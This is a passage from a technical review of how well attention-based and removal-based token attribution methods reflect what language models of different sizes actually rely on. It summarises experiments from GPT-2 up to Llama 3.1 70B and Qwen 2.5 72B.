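Hooker and colleagues noted that if several inputs carry the same information, performance may not fall until all of them are gone. Another pair of toy models from Edin and colleagues shows how much this can affect scores. Both models read two pairs of words, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. One model adds a pair's value if either word is present, and the other only if both are. A perfect highlight for the "either" model has a comprehensiveness of 0.6, which is lower than the 0.65 for the worst possible highlight for the "both" model.

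Stored knowledge can also make up for missing words. Garg and Beck's models often answered correctly from badly damaged questions. One question, about which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed, was reduced to "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?", followed by the intact answer choices. A model that knows enough physics might pick "dry palms" anyway. Larger models generally know more, so removing a word they used could change their answers less.

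This explanation is plausible, but tolerance of missing input also depends on training. Garg and Beck fine-tuned a 4-million-parameter model on number sequences in which half the entries had been overwritten. Before fine-tuning, overwriting 40 per cent of the entries reduced the model's accuracy to 50 per cent. Afterwards, the same drop required overwriting 90 per cent. The number of parameters stayed the same, and accuracy on clean sequences barely changed, from 0.999 to 0.997.

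The remedy for redundancy is to remove all copies of the information together, for example every passage that states the fact in question. Removing random pairs or groups can reveal redundancy that researchers did not expect, but requires more runs.

### Self-repair inside the model

Redundancy also exists between a model's components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In one example, when they replaced the output of layer 18 with outputs from other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to cause such redundancy.

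Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later components compensate when a single attention head is switched off. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If switching off a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

Part of this repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Switching off a head usually shortens the residual stream, so S drops to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, the change is

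Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If a logit is 10 and removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5, the remaining 9.5 is multiplied by the ratio S/S′. When that ratio is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling makes up for 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

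Other repair comes from components that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Self-repair also occurs in small models. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-2 Small, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two of that model's heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in one task. Rushing and Nanda found it in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 7B, including three sizes of Pythia, but did not measure a trend with size. The amount varied so much between heads and between tokens that they could not find a reliable summary figure. For some tokens the repair exceeded the original effect, and the model did better without the head. Larger models have more heads that could act as backups, but no one has measured whether these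 models repair a larger share of the damage.

Self-repair mainly affects tests that switch off heads or block their attention to a word. It has less effect on tests that delete the word from the input, because no backup head can copy a missing word. When testing heads, researchers can report the direct effect alongside the total change in the output, and they can switch off groups of heads together. They can also replace a head's output with its output on another text instead of with zeros, which distort S the most.

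### Confidence and accuracy

Larger models are usually more accurate and often more confident, which changes the scale of the comprehensiveness score. The score cannot exceed the model's starting confidence, so a model that starts at 0.60 can lose at most 0.60, while one that starts at 0.95 can lose up to 0.95. If a highlight contains all the decisive words, the more confident model will tend to score higher.

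A removal test deletes the highlighted words and measures how far the probability of the chosen label falls. If the highlight contains only some of the words that support that label, the more confident model can score lower. Suppose two models choose between two labels, and removing the highlighted words lowers the log-odds of the chosen label by 2 in both. If the log-odds start at 2 in the first model, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50. If they start at 6 in the second, it falls only from 0.998 to 0.982.

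| | Less confident model | More confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds before and after | 1 → −1 | 5 → 3 |
| Probability before and after | 0.731 → 0.269 | 0.993 → 0.953 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Fall in log-probability | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The removed words provided the same amount of evidence in both models, but raw comprehensiveness differs by a factor of about 11. Log-odds show the two effects as equal, but log-probabilities do not, because they also barely change near a probability of 1. No study appears to have isolated the net effect of confidence on comparisons across sizes, so it remains unknown.

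A model's accuracy also affects which outputs the test covers. If a small model gets 30 per cent of answers wrong, its average covers explanations of mistakes that the larger model didn't make. Scoring each model only on its own correct answers doesn't fix this, because the larger model's set will include harder texts. Using only texts that both models get right makes the comparison fairer, though it limits the findings to easier cases.

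### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of highlights across model sizes should control at least the following:

- The models should come from one family and have the same kind of training, and the test should use the same type of highlight on texts that all of them answer correctly.
- Each model's score needs its own reference points, ideally the best and worst possible scores and at least the score of random highlights.
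- Every model should face the same method of removal, with a second method to check that the result does not depend on the filler.
- Words or passages that carry the same information should be removed together as well as singly.
- Results should include each model's starting confidence and give effects in log-odds as well as probabilities.

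## Removal and replacement tests of attention highlights, from 350 million to 72 billion parameters

The cleanest way to test whether attention highlights get worse with size is to produce them by the same method in small and large models of one family, then check each highlight by removing or replacing words. Zhao and Shan did this for models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Other experiments reach 70 and 72 billion parameters, but they cover a single size or change other conditions along with size.

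### Three sizes of GPT and OPT

Zhao and Shan used GPT-2 with 354 million and 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, and OPT with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion. Their texts came from three datasets and averaged 35 to 50 tokens. In LongRA, a text mentions a word such as "Japan", continues with an irrelevant sentence, and stops where the model should produce a related word, here "Tokyo". In TellMeWhy, the model explains why a character in a short story did something. In WikiBio, the model continues a biography from its first two sentences.

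They damage every token according to its score instead of deleting the top tokens. Each token enters the model as a vector, and they set some of the vector's numbers to zero at random. A token with a score of 0.3 loses about 30 per cent of its numbers in the comprehensiveness test and keeps about 30 per cent in the sufficiency test. This avoids having to decide how many tokens count as highlighted.

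They then measure how far the damage moves the model's probabilities for the next token, using the Hellinger distance:

H = √(½ Σᵥ (√pᵥ − √p′ᵥ)²)

Here pᵥ and p′ᵥ are the probabilities of token v before and after the damage. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities do not overlap. With only two possible tokens, a change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a distance of about 0.32. Let H₀ be the distance when the model receives nothing but zeros. The two scores are

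soft comprehensiveness = H after removal / H₀

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H after keeping) / H₀

Higher is better for both, unlike the sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues. The published figures are log ratios:

log(score of the highlight / score of a random highlight)

A value of 0 means the highlight did as well as random scores, and a negative value means it did worse. If the logarithm is natural, 0.69 means twice the random score. Because the random highlight is tested on the same model and texts, the ratio removes some differences between models, but not differences in the best score any highlight could reach.

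The first table gives soft comprehensiveness for attention rollout and for the average of the heads in the last layer. A dagger marks values that are not significantly different from random.

| Model | Rollout, LongRA | Rollout, TellMeWhy | Rollout, WikiBio | Last layer, LongRA | Last layer, TellMeWhy | Last layer, WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 354 million | 0.49† | 0.07† | 0.02† | −0.28† | −0.04† | −0.03† |
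| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | −0.01† | 0.35† | 0.07† | 0.05† | 0.53† | 0.03† |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.02† | 0.69† | 0.13† | −0.35† | −0.34† | −0.01† |
| OPT, 350 million | −0.19† | −0.02† | 0.03† | −0.30† | −0.15† | −0.04† |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.32† | −0.01† | 0.18 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The second gives soft sufficiency.

| Model | Rollout, LongRA | Rollout, TellMeWhy | Rollout, WikiBio | Last layer, LongRA | Last layer, TellMeWhy | Last layer, WikiBio |
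|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 354 million | −0.13† | −0.07† | −0.04† | −0.10† | −0.05† | −0.48† |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | −0.08 | 0.02† | 0.08† | 0.17† | −0.09† | −0.09† |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.11† | −0.27† | −0.04† | 0.30† | −0.23† | −0.29† |
| OPT, 350 million | 0.21† | −0.08† | 0.13† | −0.74† | 0.21 | 0.28† |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | −0.19† | 0.06† | −0.32† | 0.08† | −0.26† | −0.35† |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | −0.52† | 0.01† | 0.05† | −1.05 | −0.02† | 0.02† |

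Of the 72 values, 59 are indistinguishable from random, 11 are better and 2 are worse. In the GPT models, neither highlight beats random on any task at any size, so there is no advantage over random that could decline with size.

The OPT results change with model size, but not consistently. On comprehensiveness, neither highlight is better than random at 350 million parameters, but both are significantly better on all three tasks at 6.7 billion. Some of these gains are trivial, such as one of 0.002, a difference of about 0.2 per cent. On sufficiency, the last-layer highlight worsens as the models grow, with its average falling from −0.09 to −0.17 and then −0.35, although most of the individual values are too noisy to distinguish from random.

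The models also differ in more than size. GPT-J comes from a different developer than GPT-2 and has more parameters but fewer layers than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 (28 compared with 48). The two smaller OPT models both have 24 layers. For the largest OPT model, Zhao and Shan used Erebus, a version that the KoboldAI project had fine-tuned on fiction. They also kept only those LongRA texts on which a model gave the same answer with and without the irrelevant sentence, which left between 37 and 149 texts per model. For GPT-J and the largest OPT model, Zhao and Shan's published averages do not match their task-by-task values. For example, rollout's comprehensiveness on GPT-J averages 0.28 across the three tasks above but appears as −0.03 in their summary.

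The mean over all heads and layers gives a different picture. The last column is the average over the three tasks.

| Model | Comprehensiveness, LongRA | Comprehensiveness, TellMeWhy | Comprehensiveness, WikiBio | Sufficiency, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 354 million | −0.23† | 3.14 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.05† | 4.29 | 0.30† | 0.45 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | −0.67† | 3.54 | 1.29 | −1.17 |
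| OPT, 350 million | −0.31† | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | −0.09† | 0.80 | 1.89 | 0.23 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | −0.43† | 1.17 | 2.76 | 0.58 |

In OPT, this highlight improves with model size on TellMeWhy and WikiBio, and its average sufficiency also improves. On LongRA, the task in which one word most clearly decides the answer, its comprehensiveness is never better than random.

The high TellMeWhy and WikiBio values may partly reflect attention sinks. If the mean gives most of its weight to the first token, the test removes most of that token's vector, which could disturb the model regardless of the token's meaning. Rollout should also favour the first token, but it has no comparably high values, so the cause remains unclear.

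The test can detect a good highlight at every model size. ReAGent, the replacement-based method that Zhao and Shan propose, scores between 4.0 and 7.6 for comprehensiveness on LongRA in all six models. ReAGent has an advantage on this test because it derives its word scores from what happens when words change, but its results rule out an insensitive test as the only reason the attention highlights fail.

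### Replacement effects in models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters

Jin and colleagues compared RIFT, which scores a token by its best route alone, with rollout and attention flow. They used four models: the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 before and after instruction tuning, and instruction-tuned versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. All three methods start from the matrices that rollout multiplies, in which the residual connection has half the weight.

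Suppose a token stays in place for two layers and moves to the answer position in a third. Each stay has a strength of at least 0.5, so its resistance is at most 2. If the move uses an attention weight of 0.5, halving it gives a strength of 0.25 and a resistance of 4. The total resistance is at most 8, and the score is at least 1/8, or 0.125. If the attention weight is 0.02 instead, the resistance of the move is 100 and the score drops to about 0.01. A single weak link therefore gives a route a low score, however many such routes there are.

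Most of the prompts are artificial. Some list records such as "river: M" and ask for the letter that belongs to a word. Others require two lookups in a row, or give each word two conflicting letters and ask for the first. Jin and colleagues also used questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt they picked 12 tokens and replaced them one at a time with a token of the same kind, for example a letter with an unused letter. They recorded the change in the log-probability of the answer for the Wikipedia questions. For the artificial prompts, they recorded the change in the gap between the logits of the correct letter and a letter that was not among the possible values. They used Spearman correlation to compare the sizes of the 12 changes with each highlight.

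The effect of replacing a token depends on the new token as well as the old one. Replacing "river" with "stone" might change the logit gap by 3, and replacing it with "cloud" by only 1. Jin and colleagues therefore replaced every token twice, with different random substitutes, and found a correlation of 0.59 to 0.71 between the two sets of effects. RIFT's correlation with a single set was 0.48 to 0.63, or 77 to 96 per cent of the correlation between the two sets.

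This agreement is a useful yardstick but not a strict ceiling, because the second replacement is itself noisy. If two replacements agree at r and their noise is independent, a perfect highlight would correlate with one of them at about √r, and with their average at about

√(2r / (1 + r))

For r = 0.67, these values are 0.82 and 0.90. RIFT's correlations with the average, between 0.52 and 0.68, are therefore good but well below what a perfect highlight could reach.

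The table shows correlations with the average of the two replacements. The rollout and flow columns are calculated from RIFT's published advantage over them. "Interleaved" means that filler text separates the records in every prompt. In the mixed layout, the filler sometimes comes in one block before the records.

| Model | Texts | Agreement of two replacements | RIFT | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
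| Qwen3 1.7B, base | Mixed | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | Interleaved | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instruction-tuned | Mixed | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instruction-tuned | Interleaved | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instruction-tuned | Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | Mixed | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
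| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | Mixed | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | Interleaved | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | Wikipedia | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

Comparing the 1.7-billion and 4-billion models on the mixed prompts provides little evidence of an effect of size. Rollout falls from 0.29 in the instruction-tuned 1.7-billion model to 0.03 in the 4-billion one, and RIFT falls from 0.63 to 0.53. But the base version of the 1.7-billion model has 0.06 and 0.53, almost the same as the 4-billion model. The tasks also differ, because Jin and colleagues gave each model only tasks on which it answered at least 80 per cent of a screening set correctly. The 4-billion model's prompts included first-value questions, which the instruction-tuned 1.7-billion model's did not.

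The experiment clearly shows that rollout and flow go wrong by favouring early tokens. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tested tokens exactly in the order in which they appeared. Rollout's scores correlated negatively with closeness to the answer, at between −0.54 and −0.91. The tokens' actual effects were nearly unrelated to position.

Jin and colleagues then calculated the highlights from only the first few layers of the two 1.7-billion-parameter models. Rollout favoured tokens near the answer when it used two layers (a correlation of 0.59 with position) but early tokens when it used all 28 (−0.66). RIFT stayed weakly related to position throughout, with a correlation of 0.14 when it used all layers. These results fit the path-counting argument that products over many layers favour early tokens. The test also separates the effect of depth from that of model size, since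 only the number of layers in the highlight changed.

A much simpler score also beats rollout. It rates each token by the largest head-averaged attention weight the token receives from the answer position in any layer. Its correlations, calculated by subtracting RIFT's published advantage, are between 0.38 and 0.60. The weights therefore contain the information, but rollout obscures it by combining too many routes.

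RIFT's best route from the token containing the answer was a single jump in 94 to 100 per cent of prompts. On the artificial tasks, this jump was usually at layer 20 of 28 in both 1.7-billion-parameter models and at layer 25 of 36 in the 4-billion-parameter model, about 70 per cent of the way through each. The larger Qwen3 model appears to read the answer at a similar relative depth, although Jin and colleagues did not confirm this by intervening on the layer.

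Much of RIFT's correlation comes from separating relevant words from filler, and the 12 tested tokens include more relevant words than a random sample would. On the artificial tasks, just marking the relevant records gives a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, which is higher than RIFT's. The Wikipedia results are more impressive, because RIFT ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama, while rollout, flow and closeness to the answer each did so in at most 13. When the direction of the effect counts, RIFT's correlations drop to between 0.29 and 0.47, as one would expect, since it gives no negative scores.

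### Tests at 7 and 8 billion parameters

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) masked the words that received the most attention and counted how often the model changed its label. In each text, they masked as many words as human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. The models had to classify how two sentences relate (e-SNLI), whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER), and which medical profession a biography describes (MedicalBios). The table shows the percentage of labels that changed when words were masked, for fine-tuned models. For the gradient column, the researchers ranked words by how sensitive the output is to them.

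| Task | Model | Attention | Gradient | Random words | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral 7B | 43.7 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI | Llama 2 7B | 31.3 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI | Llama 3 8B | 29.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| FEVER | Mistral 7B | 11.3 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| FEVER | Llama 2 7B | 9.0 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| FEVER | Llama 3 8B | 11.3 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 18.0 |
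| MedicalBios | Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 15.9 | 2.7 | 14.2 |
| MedicalBios | Llama 2 7B | 14.2 | 16.8 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| MedicalBios | Llama 3 8B | 10.7 | 15.2 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

In all nine cases, attention did better than random words but worse than gradients. Its lead over random words on e-SNLI varied from 16.7 points in Mistral 7B to 1.3 points in Llama 3 8B, even though the models are almost the same size. A similar difference between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one could therefore have causes other than size.

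Comparing models of different sizes before fine-tuning can be misleading. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 7B answered "entailment" for more than 80 per cent of the examples, and masking every word of the input changed none of its labels, so no highlight could score well. A larger model that could do the task without fine-tuning would have higher scores for every highlight, which could look like an improvement in explanations. By contrast, on MedicalBios, where the models were already accurate, fine-tuning lowered the attention result for Mistral 7B from 24.8 to 12.4 per cent. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned additional cues and depended less on the masked words.

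Rollout also performed poorly in an 8-billion-parameter model. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions about Wikipedia text. The test blocked the model's attention to one token after another, once starting with the tokens a highlight ranked lowest and once with those it ranked highest. It measured how closely the new answers matched the original by word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the overlap when the lowest-ranked tokens went first minus the overlap when the highest-ranked went first. A good highlight scores high, because removing unimportant tokens first leaves the answer intact for longer.

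| Method | Faithfulness score | Ranking of the answer words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.006 | 0.113 |
| Attention rollout | 0.082 | 0.147 |
| AtMan (weakens attention to each token in turn) | 0.055 | 0.315 |
| Attention consistency | 0.315 | 0.601 |
| AttnLRP (traces relevance back through the network) | 0.323 | 0.565 |

Attention consistency, their own method, uses the same recorded weights as rollout but does not follow routes through other positions. In each layer it takes the largest weight that any head at the output position gives to an input token. It then multiplies the results across layers:

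score of token j = Πₗ (0.8 × largest weight in layer l + 0.2)

The added 0.2 keeps a token's score from falling almost to zero when one layer assigns it no attention. A small correction also accounts for attention to words that the model has already generated.

The second column of results measures how highly each method ranks the words of the correct answer, where 1 is best. When Lan and colleagues replaced the largest weight with the average over heads, this value fell only from 0.601 to 0.570, still far above rollout's 0.147. Averaging heads therefore explains little of rollout's weakness here. The main difference is that rollout chains weights through intermediate positions, as in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 experiments. Lan and colleagues did not repeat the faithfulness test with averaged heads, so this result applies only to finding the answer.

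### Attention summed over all heads at 70 and 72 billion

The largest models with a usable test are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Liu and colleagues gave them questions with accompanying texts from SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, which use Wikipedia, and QASPER, which uses research papers. Prompts averaged 1,249 to 4,116 tokens in 38 to 50 passages. A passage is a sentence in the first two datasets and a paragraph in QASPER. Each passage's highlight is the total attention to its tokens across every head and layer.

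The score, mean average precision, measures how near the top a highlight ranks the passages with exceptionally large leave-one-out effects. If two passages have such effects and the highlight ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, for an average of 0.75. Ranking them first and second would give 1. The final score is the mean over about 1,000 questions per dataset.

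Liu and colleagues compared attention with gradient size, the similarity in meaning between a passage and the answer, and ContextCite, which removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. They also tested AttriBoT, their collection of shortcuts for estimating leave-one-out effects, such as using a smaller model and first removing whole paragraphs to find those worth examining. They plot the scores but don't tabulate them. In Llama 3.1 70B, AttriBoT was more accurate than attention on all three datasets, with similar or less compute.

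Attention did unexpectedly well in Qwen 2.5 72B. Its mean average precision on HotpotQA was about 10 points higher than in Llama 3.1 70B, and AttriBoT no longer beat it at every level of compute. The two models differ in size by less than 3 per cent, so something else, such as architecture or training, must explain the difference. Attention highlights are therefore not uniformly poor at this scale, even when they combine every head. Liu and colleagues did not compare the smaller models' attention with those models' own leave-one-out effects, so their results do not show whether the match was better or worse at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

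The rollout figures in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) cannot be used to extend the comparison to 70 billion parameters, because some of them match results published earlier for a different method. The paper lists soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency for rollout in GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 14B and Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-J, the six rollout values are 0.41, 0.25 and 1.91 for comprehensiveness and −0.01, −0.09 and 0.46 for sufficiency. After rounding, all six match the averages that Zhao and Shan had published for LIME across six models. The rollout value for Llama 3.1 70B is −1.48 on all three tasks, the same as the earlier average for LIME in the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. Several other rows in the paper also match earlier results for different methods.

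The other main test by Pramanik and colleagues scales importance scores to sum to 1, then subtracts the share on an irrelevant passage from the share on the relevant one. Their scores are never negative, so the result cannot exceed 1, but they report values of up to 5.10 for their own method. The apparent fall in rollout's comprehensiveness from 6 to 70 billion parameters is therefore not evidence about the effect of model size.

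### Whether the causes change with size

Attention highlights could match a larger model's behaviour less well because its attention weights differ or because different words cause its output. Liu and colleagues provide evidence on the second possibility. They took the answers that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for HotpotQA and used smaller Llama models to calculate how much removing each sentence lowered the log-probability of those answers. The Pearson correlation with the effects in the 70-billion-parameter model was 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

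On this task, the sentences that support an answer are therefore largely the same across a seventyfold range of model sizes. If an attention highlight matched these effects well at 1 billion parameters but poorly at 70 billion, the most likely reason would be a change in the attention weights or in how the highlight combines them.

The inference is not airtight. Suppose a highlight correlates at r with the effects in the small model, and those effects correlate at c with the effects in the large model. If the highlight itself stays the same, its correlation with the large model's effects must lie in the range

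rc ± √((1 − r²)(1 − c²))

With r = 0.5 and c = 0.94, the range is 0.17 to 0.77. If the differences between the two models' effects are unrelated to the highlight, the expected value is 0.47, only 0.03 below r. The value would fall to 0.17 only if the effects had changed in exactly the respect that the highlight captured, which is possible but unlikely.

Because the correlations are high, removing sentences from a small model's input gives a close estimate of which ones influenced the 70-billion model, without using its attention weights. HotpotQA texts have about 41 sentences, and removing each one in turn from the 1-billion model's input takes less computation than a single run of the 70-billion model. The estimate is imperfect even with the 8-billion model, whose top ten sentences included 85 per cent of those with exceptionally large effects in the 70-billion model.

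Several features of the experiment favour agreement between sizes. All models scored the same answer, whereas a small model writing its own might have produced a different one based on different sentences. Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few sentences with large effects, so it could be high even if the models disagreed about the rest. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model also learned partly from the outputs of larger Llama models. When Liu and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a model from another family, to estimate the effects in Llama 3.1 70B, the results were somewhat worse.

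HotpotQA questions also come with the text needed to answer them. When the large model knows the answer from training and the small one has to find it in the text, removing the relevant sentence could affect the two models very differently.

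## Tests in which the passage the model used is known

In a removal test, researchers infer what caused an answer from how the model reacts to damaged text. Sun and colleagues avoid this inference by building inputs for which the answer shows its source. They first ask a model a question without a passage to find out what it remembers from training, then add a passage that gives a different answer and ask again. In the Newport County example, a model that answers "Ankara" used the passage, so a good highlight should point there, while a model that still answers "Newport" relied on memory.

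### Inputs and measures

The benchmark has four types of input, each with two possible answers:

| Input | Passages | Answers and their sources |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club's headquarters are in Ankara | Ankara (passage), Newport (memory) |
| Irrelevant | A wrestling company's headquarters are in Santiago | Santiago (passage), Newport (memory) |
| Double-conflicting | The club is in Ankara; the club is in Calgary | Ankara (first passage), Calgary (second) |
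| Mixed | The wrestling company is in Santiago; the club is in Ankara | Santiago (first passage), Ankara (second) |

Sun and colleagues also swap the two passages, to separate the effect of position from that of content.

The questions come from four datasets. In World Capital and CounterFact, each passage is one short sentence, such as a statement that the capital of Afghanistan is Valletta. Passages that contradict the model's memory have an average length of 593 in ConflictQA and 705 in Fakepedia. The unit is not stated, but it is almost certainly characters, because World Capital's single sentences average 38. That would make the "long" passages only about 100 to 120 words.

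Three measures test the highlights, mainly using their top five tokens. The rank margin compares texts in which the model used different sources:

rank margin = average rank of the passage's tokens when the model used memory − their average rank when it used the passage

Rank 1 is the top, so a good highlight has a positive margin. If the average rank is 3.4 for answers from memory and 2.9 for answers from the passage, the margin is 0.5.

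Another measure is how well the highlight's highest scores within the passage predict the source:

share of uncertainty removed = 1 − H(source | scores) / H(source)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit when two sources are equally common and 0 when the source is certain. To estimate the remaining entropy, Sun and colleagues find the five texts with the most similar scores and count how many of them have each source. If four of the five always share a source, 0.72 bits remain and the highlight has removed 28 per cent of the uncertainty. As a check against overfitting, they also train a small classifier on the same scores and count the bits it uses to encode the sources.

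The last measure is the reciprocal rank of the answer token, which is 1 if "Ankara" ranks first in the highlight and 0.25 if it ranks fourth.

### Four highlights in five models

Sun and colleagues compare four highlights on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 and 6.9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion). The removal highlight scores each token by how far the answer's logit falls when that token is removed. Integrated gradients average the gradients over ten steps from an input made only of padding to the real text. The attention highlight and MechLight each show the attention weights of a single head. The head comes from the last layer for the attention highlight and from any layer for MechLight, so any difference between these two comes from the choice of head.

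The table gives the published summary figures. The rank figures are means unless marked as medians, so small differences between them mean little.

| Highlight | Uncertainty removed, one conflicting passage | Uncertainty removed, two passages | Answer token, one conflicting passage | Answer token, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 19.8%, in half of the cases | 17.9% | 0.175 (median) | not given |
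| Integrated gradients | about 9% | little | 0.310 (median) | 0.436 |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | little | 0.147 | 0.162 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 (median) | 0.526 |

With one conflicting passage, the attention highlight left about 91 per cent of the uncertainty about the source unresolved. MechLight did better but still left more than four-fifths. The removal highlight did slightly better than MechLight, but its results varied the most between models and datasets. All four highlights predicted the source better when the passage was irrelevant to the question, and in that case MechLight did better than the removal highlight.

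These percentages are more reliable as a ranking than as amounts. The estimate uses only five neighbours, so it tends to be above zero even when the scores carry no information. In that case, if the two sources are equally common, the published formula gives about 17 per cent on average. The 9 per cent for attention is below that, so the actual calculation probably differed from the formula. MechLight's lead over attention does not depend on this estimate alone, because the classifier and the rank margins show a similar pattern.

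One likely reason for that lead is that, in the Qwen3 models Jin and colleagues tested, the answer usually seemed to enter the final position about 70 per cent of the way through the layers. A last-layer head can then raise the answer's score by attending to the final position itself rather than to the passage. MechLight can instead pick the earlier head that fetched the answer from the passage.

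MechLight also has an advantage over the other highlights, because the benchmark supplies the rival answer that it needs to choose its head. In ordinary use, someone would have to find that answer by asking the question again without the passage, or by collecting candidate answers from the passages.

Integrated gradients are nearly as good as MechLight at finding the answer token but no better than attention at predicting whether the model used the passage or its memory. So even when a highlight marks the "Ankara" that the model copied, it isn't reliable evidence that the model used the passage.

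### Chance and the length of the text

The attention highlight's score for finding the answer token may be no better than chance. If a highlight ranks N tokens at random, the expected reciprocal rank of one of them is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / N

A random highlight would score about 0.29 on a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.04 on a passage of 150. Attention scored 0.147, while a random highlight would average about 0.17 over two datasets of each kind, or about 0.11 if the ranking also includes the question.

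Under the formula, the score also falls with length even if a highlight's quality stays the same. With one conflicting passage from ConflictQA, all four highlights did poorly at placing the answer among the top ten tokens, partly because there were more tokens to rank. But length also makes highlights worse in a way the formula cannot explain. With two long passages, each highlight sometimes ranked the unused passage above the one the model had used, whereas a random highlight would favour neither on average.

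### A bias towards one of the two passages

With two long passages, attention and MechLight favour the earlier one, while removal and integrated gradients favour the later one, which is next to the question. The bias remains when Sun and colleagues swap the passages, so it does not come from their content. The attention-based highlights' bias towards the earlier passage is consistent with the advantage that the mask gives to early tokens.

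MechLight can still contain information about the source despite this bias. An invented example shows how:

| The model answered from | Mean rank of first passage's tokens | Mean rank of second passage's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First passage | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Second passage | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Each passage ranks 0.6 places higher when the model uses it than when it does not, so the highlight responds to the source, but the first passage ranks higher in both rows. A researcher comparing many texts could correct for this bias and recover the source, but a reader who sees only one heatmap would conclude that the model used the first passage, even when it used the second. MechLight shows this pattern on the longer datasets. Its margins between groups of texts are consistently positive, but its margins within a text are negative when the answer comes from the second passage.

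### Where MechLight looks when it misses the answer

Sun and colleagues also examined 50 cases per dataset in which the model copied the answer from the passage but none of the top five tokens matched the answer. In about a third of the failures on the two short datasets, the highlight marked generic words such as "The" or "Fact". In about half of the ConflictQA failures and a third of the Fakepedia ones, it marked descriptive words or names near the answer. It marked words from the question in about half of the World Capital and ConflictQA failures and a quarter of the others.

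Some of these highlights may still be right about the route the information took. The question comes after the passage, so earlier layers may already have copied the answer into the question's tokens, and the chosen head may have read it there. The highlight would then correctly show where the head looked, but not where the answer came from. This cannot explain every case. One highlight marked "Veteran producer and studio head", the words just before the answer, Dore Schary, and the causal mask prevents those earlier positions from receiving any information about the name.

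Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists MechLight's reliance on a single head as a limitation, because one head may not capture all the information behind a decision.

### High removal scores and low source accuracy

Sun and colleagues ran ordinary removal tests on two of the five models, masking up to five tokens in short texts and up to 5 per cent of the tokens in long ones. These are the comprehensiveness scores, where higher counts as more faithful:

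| Model | Text | Removal | Integrated gradients | Attention | MechLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
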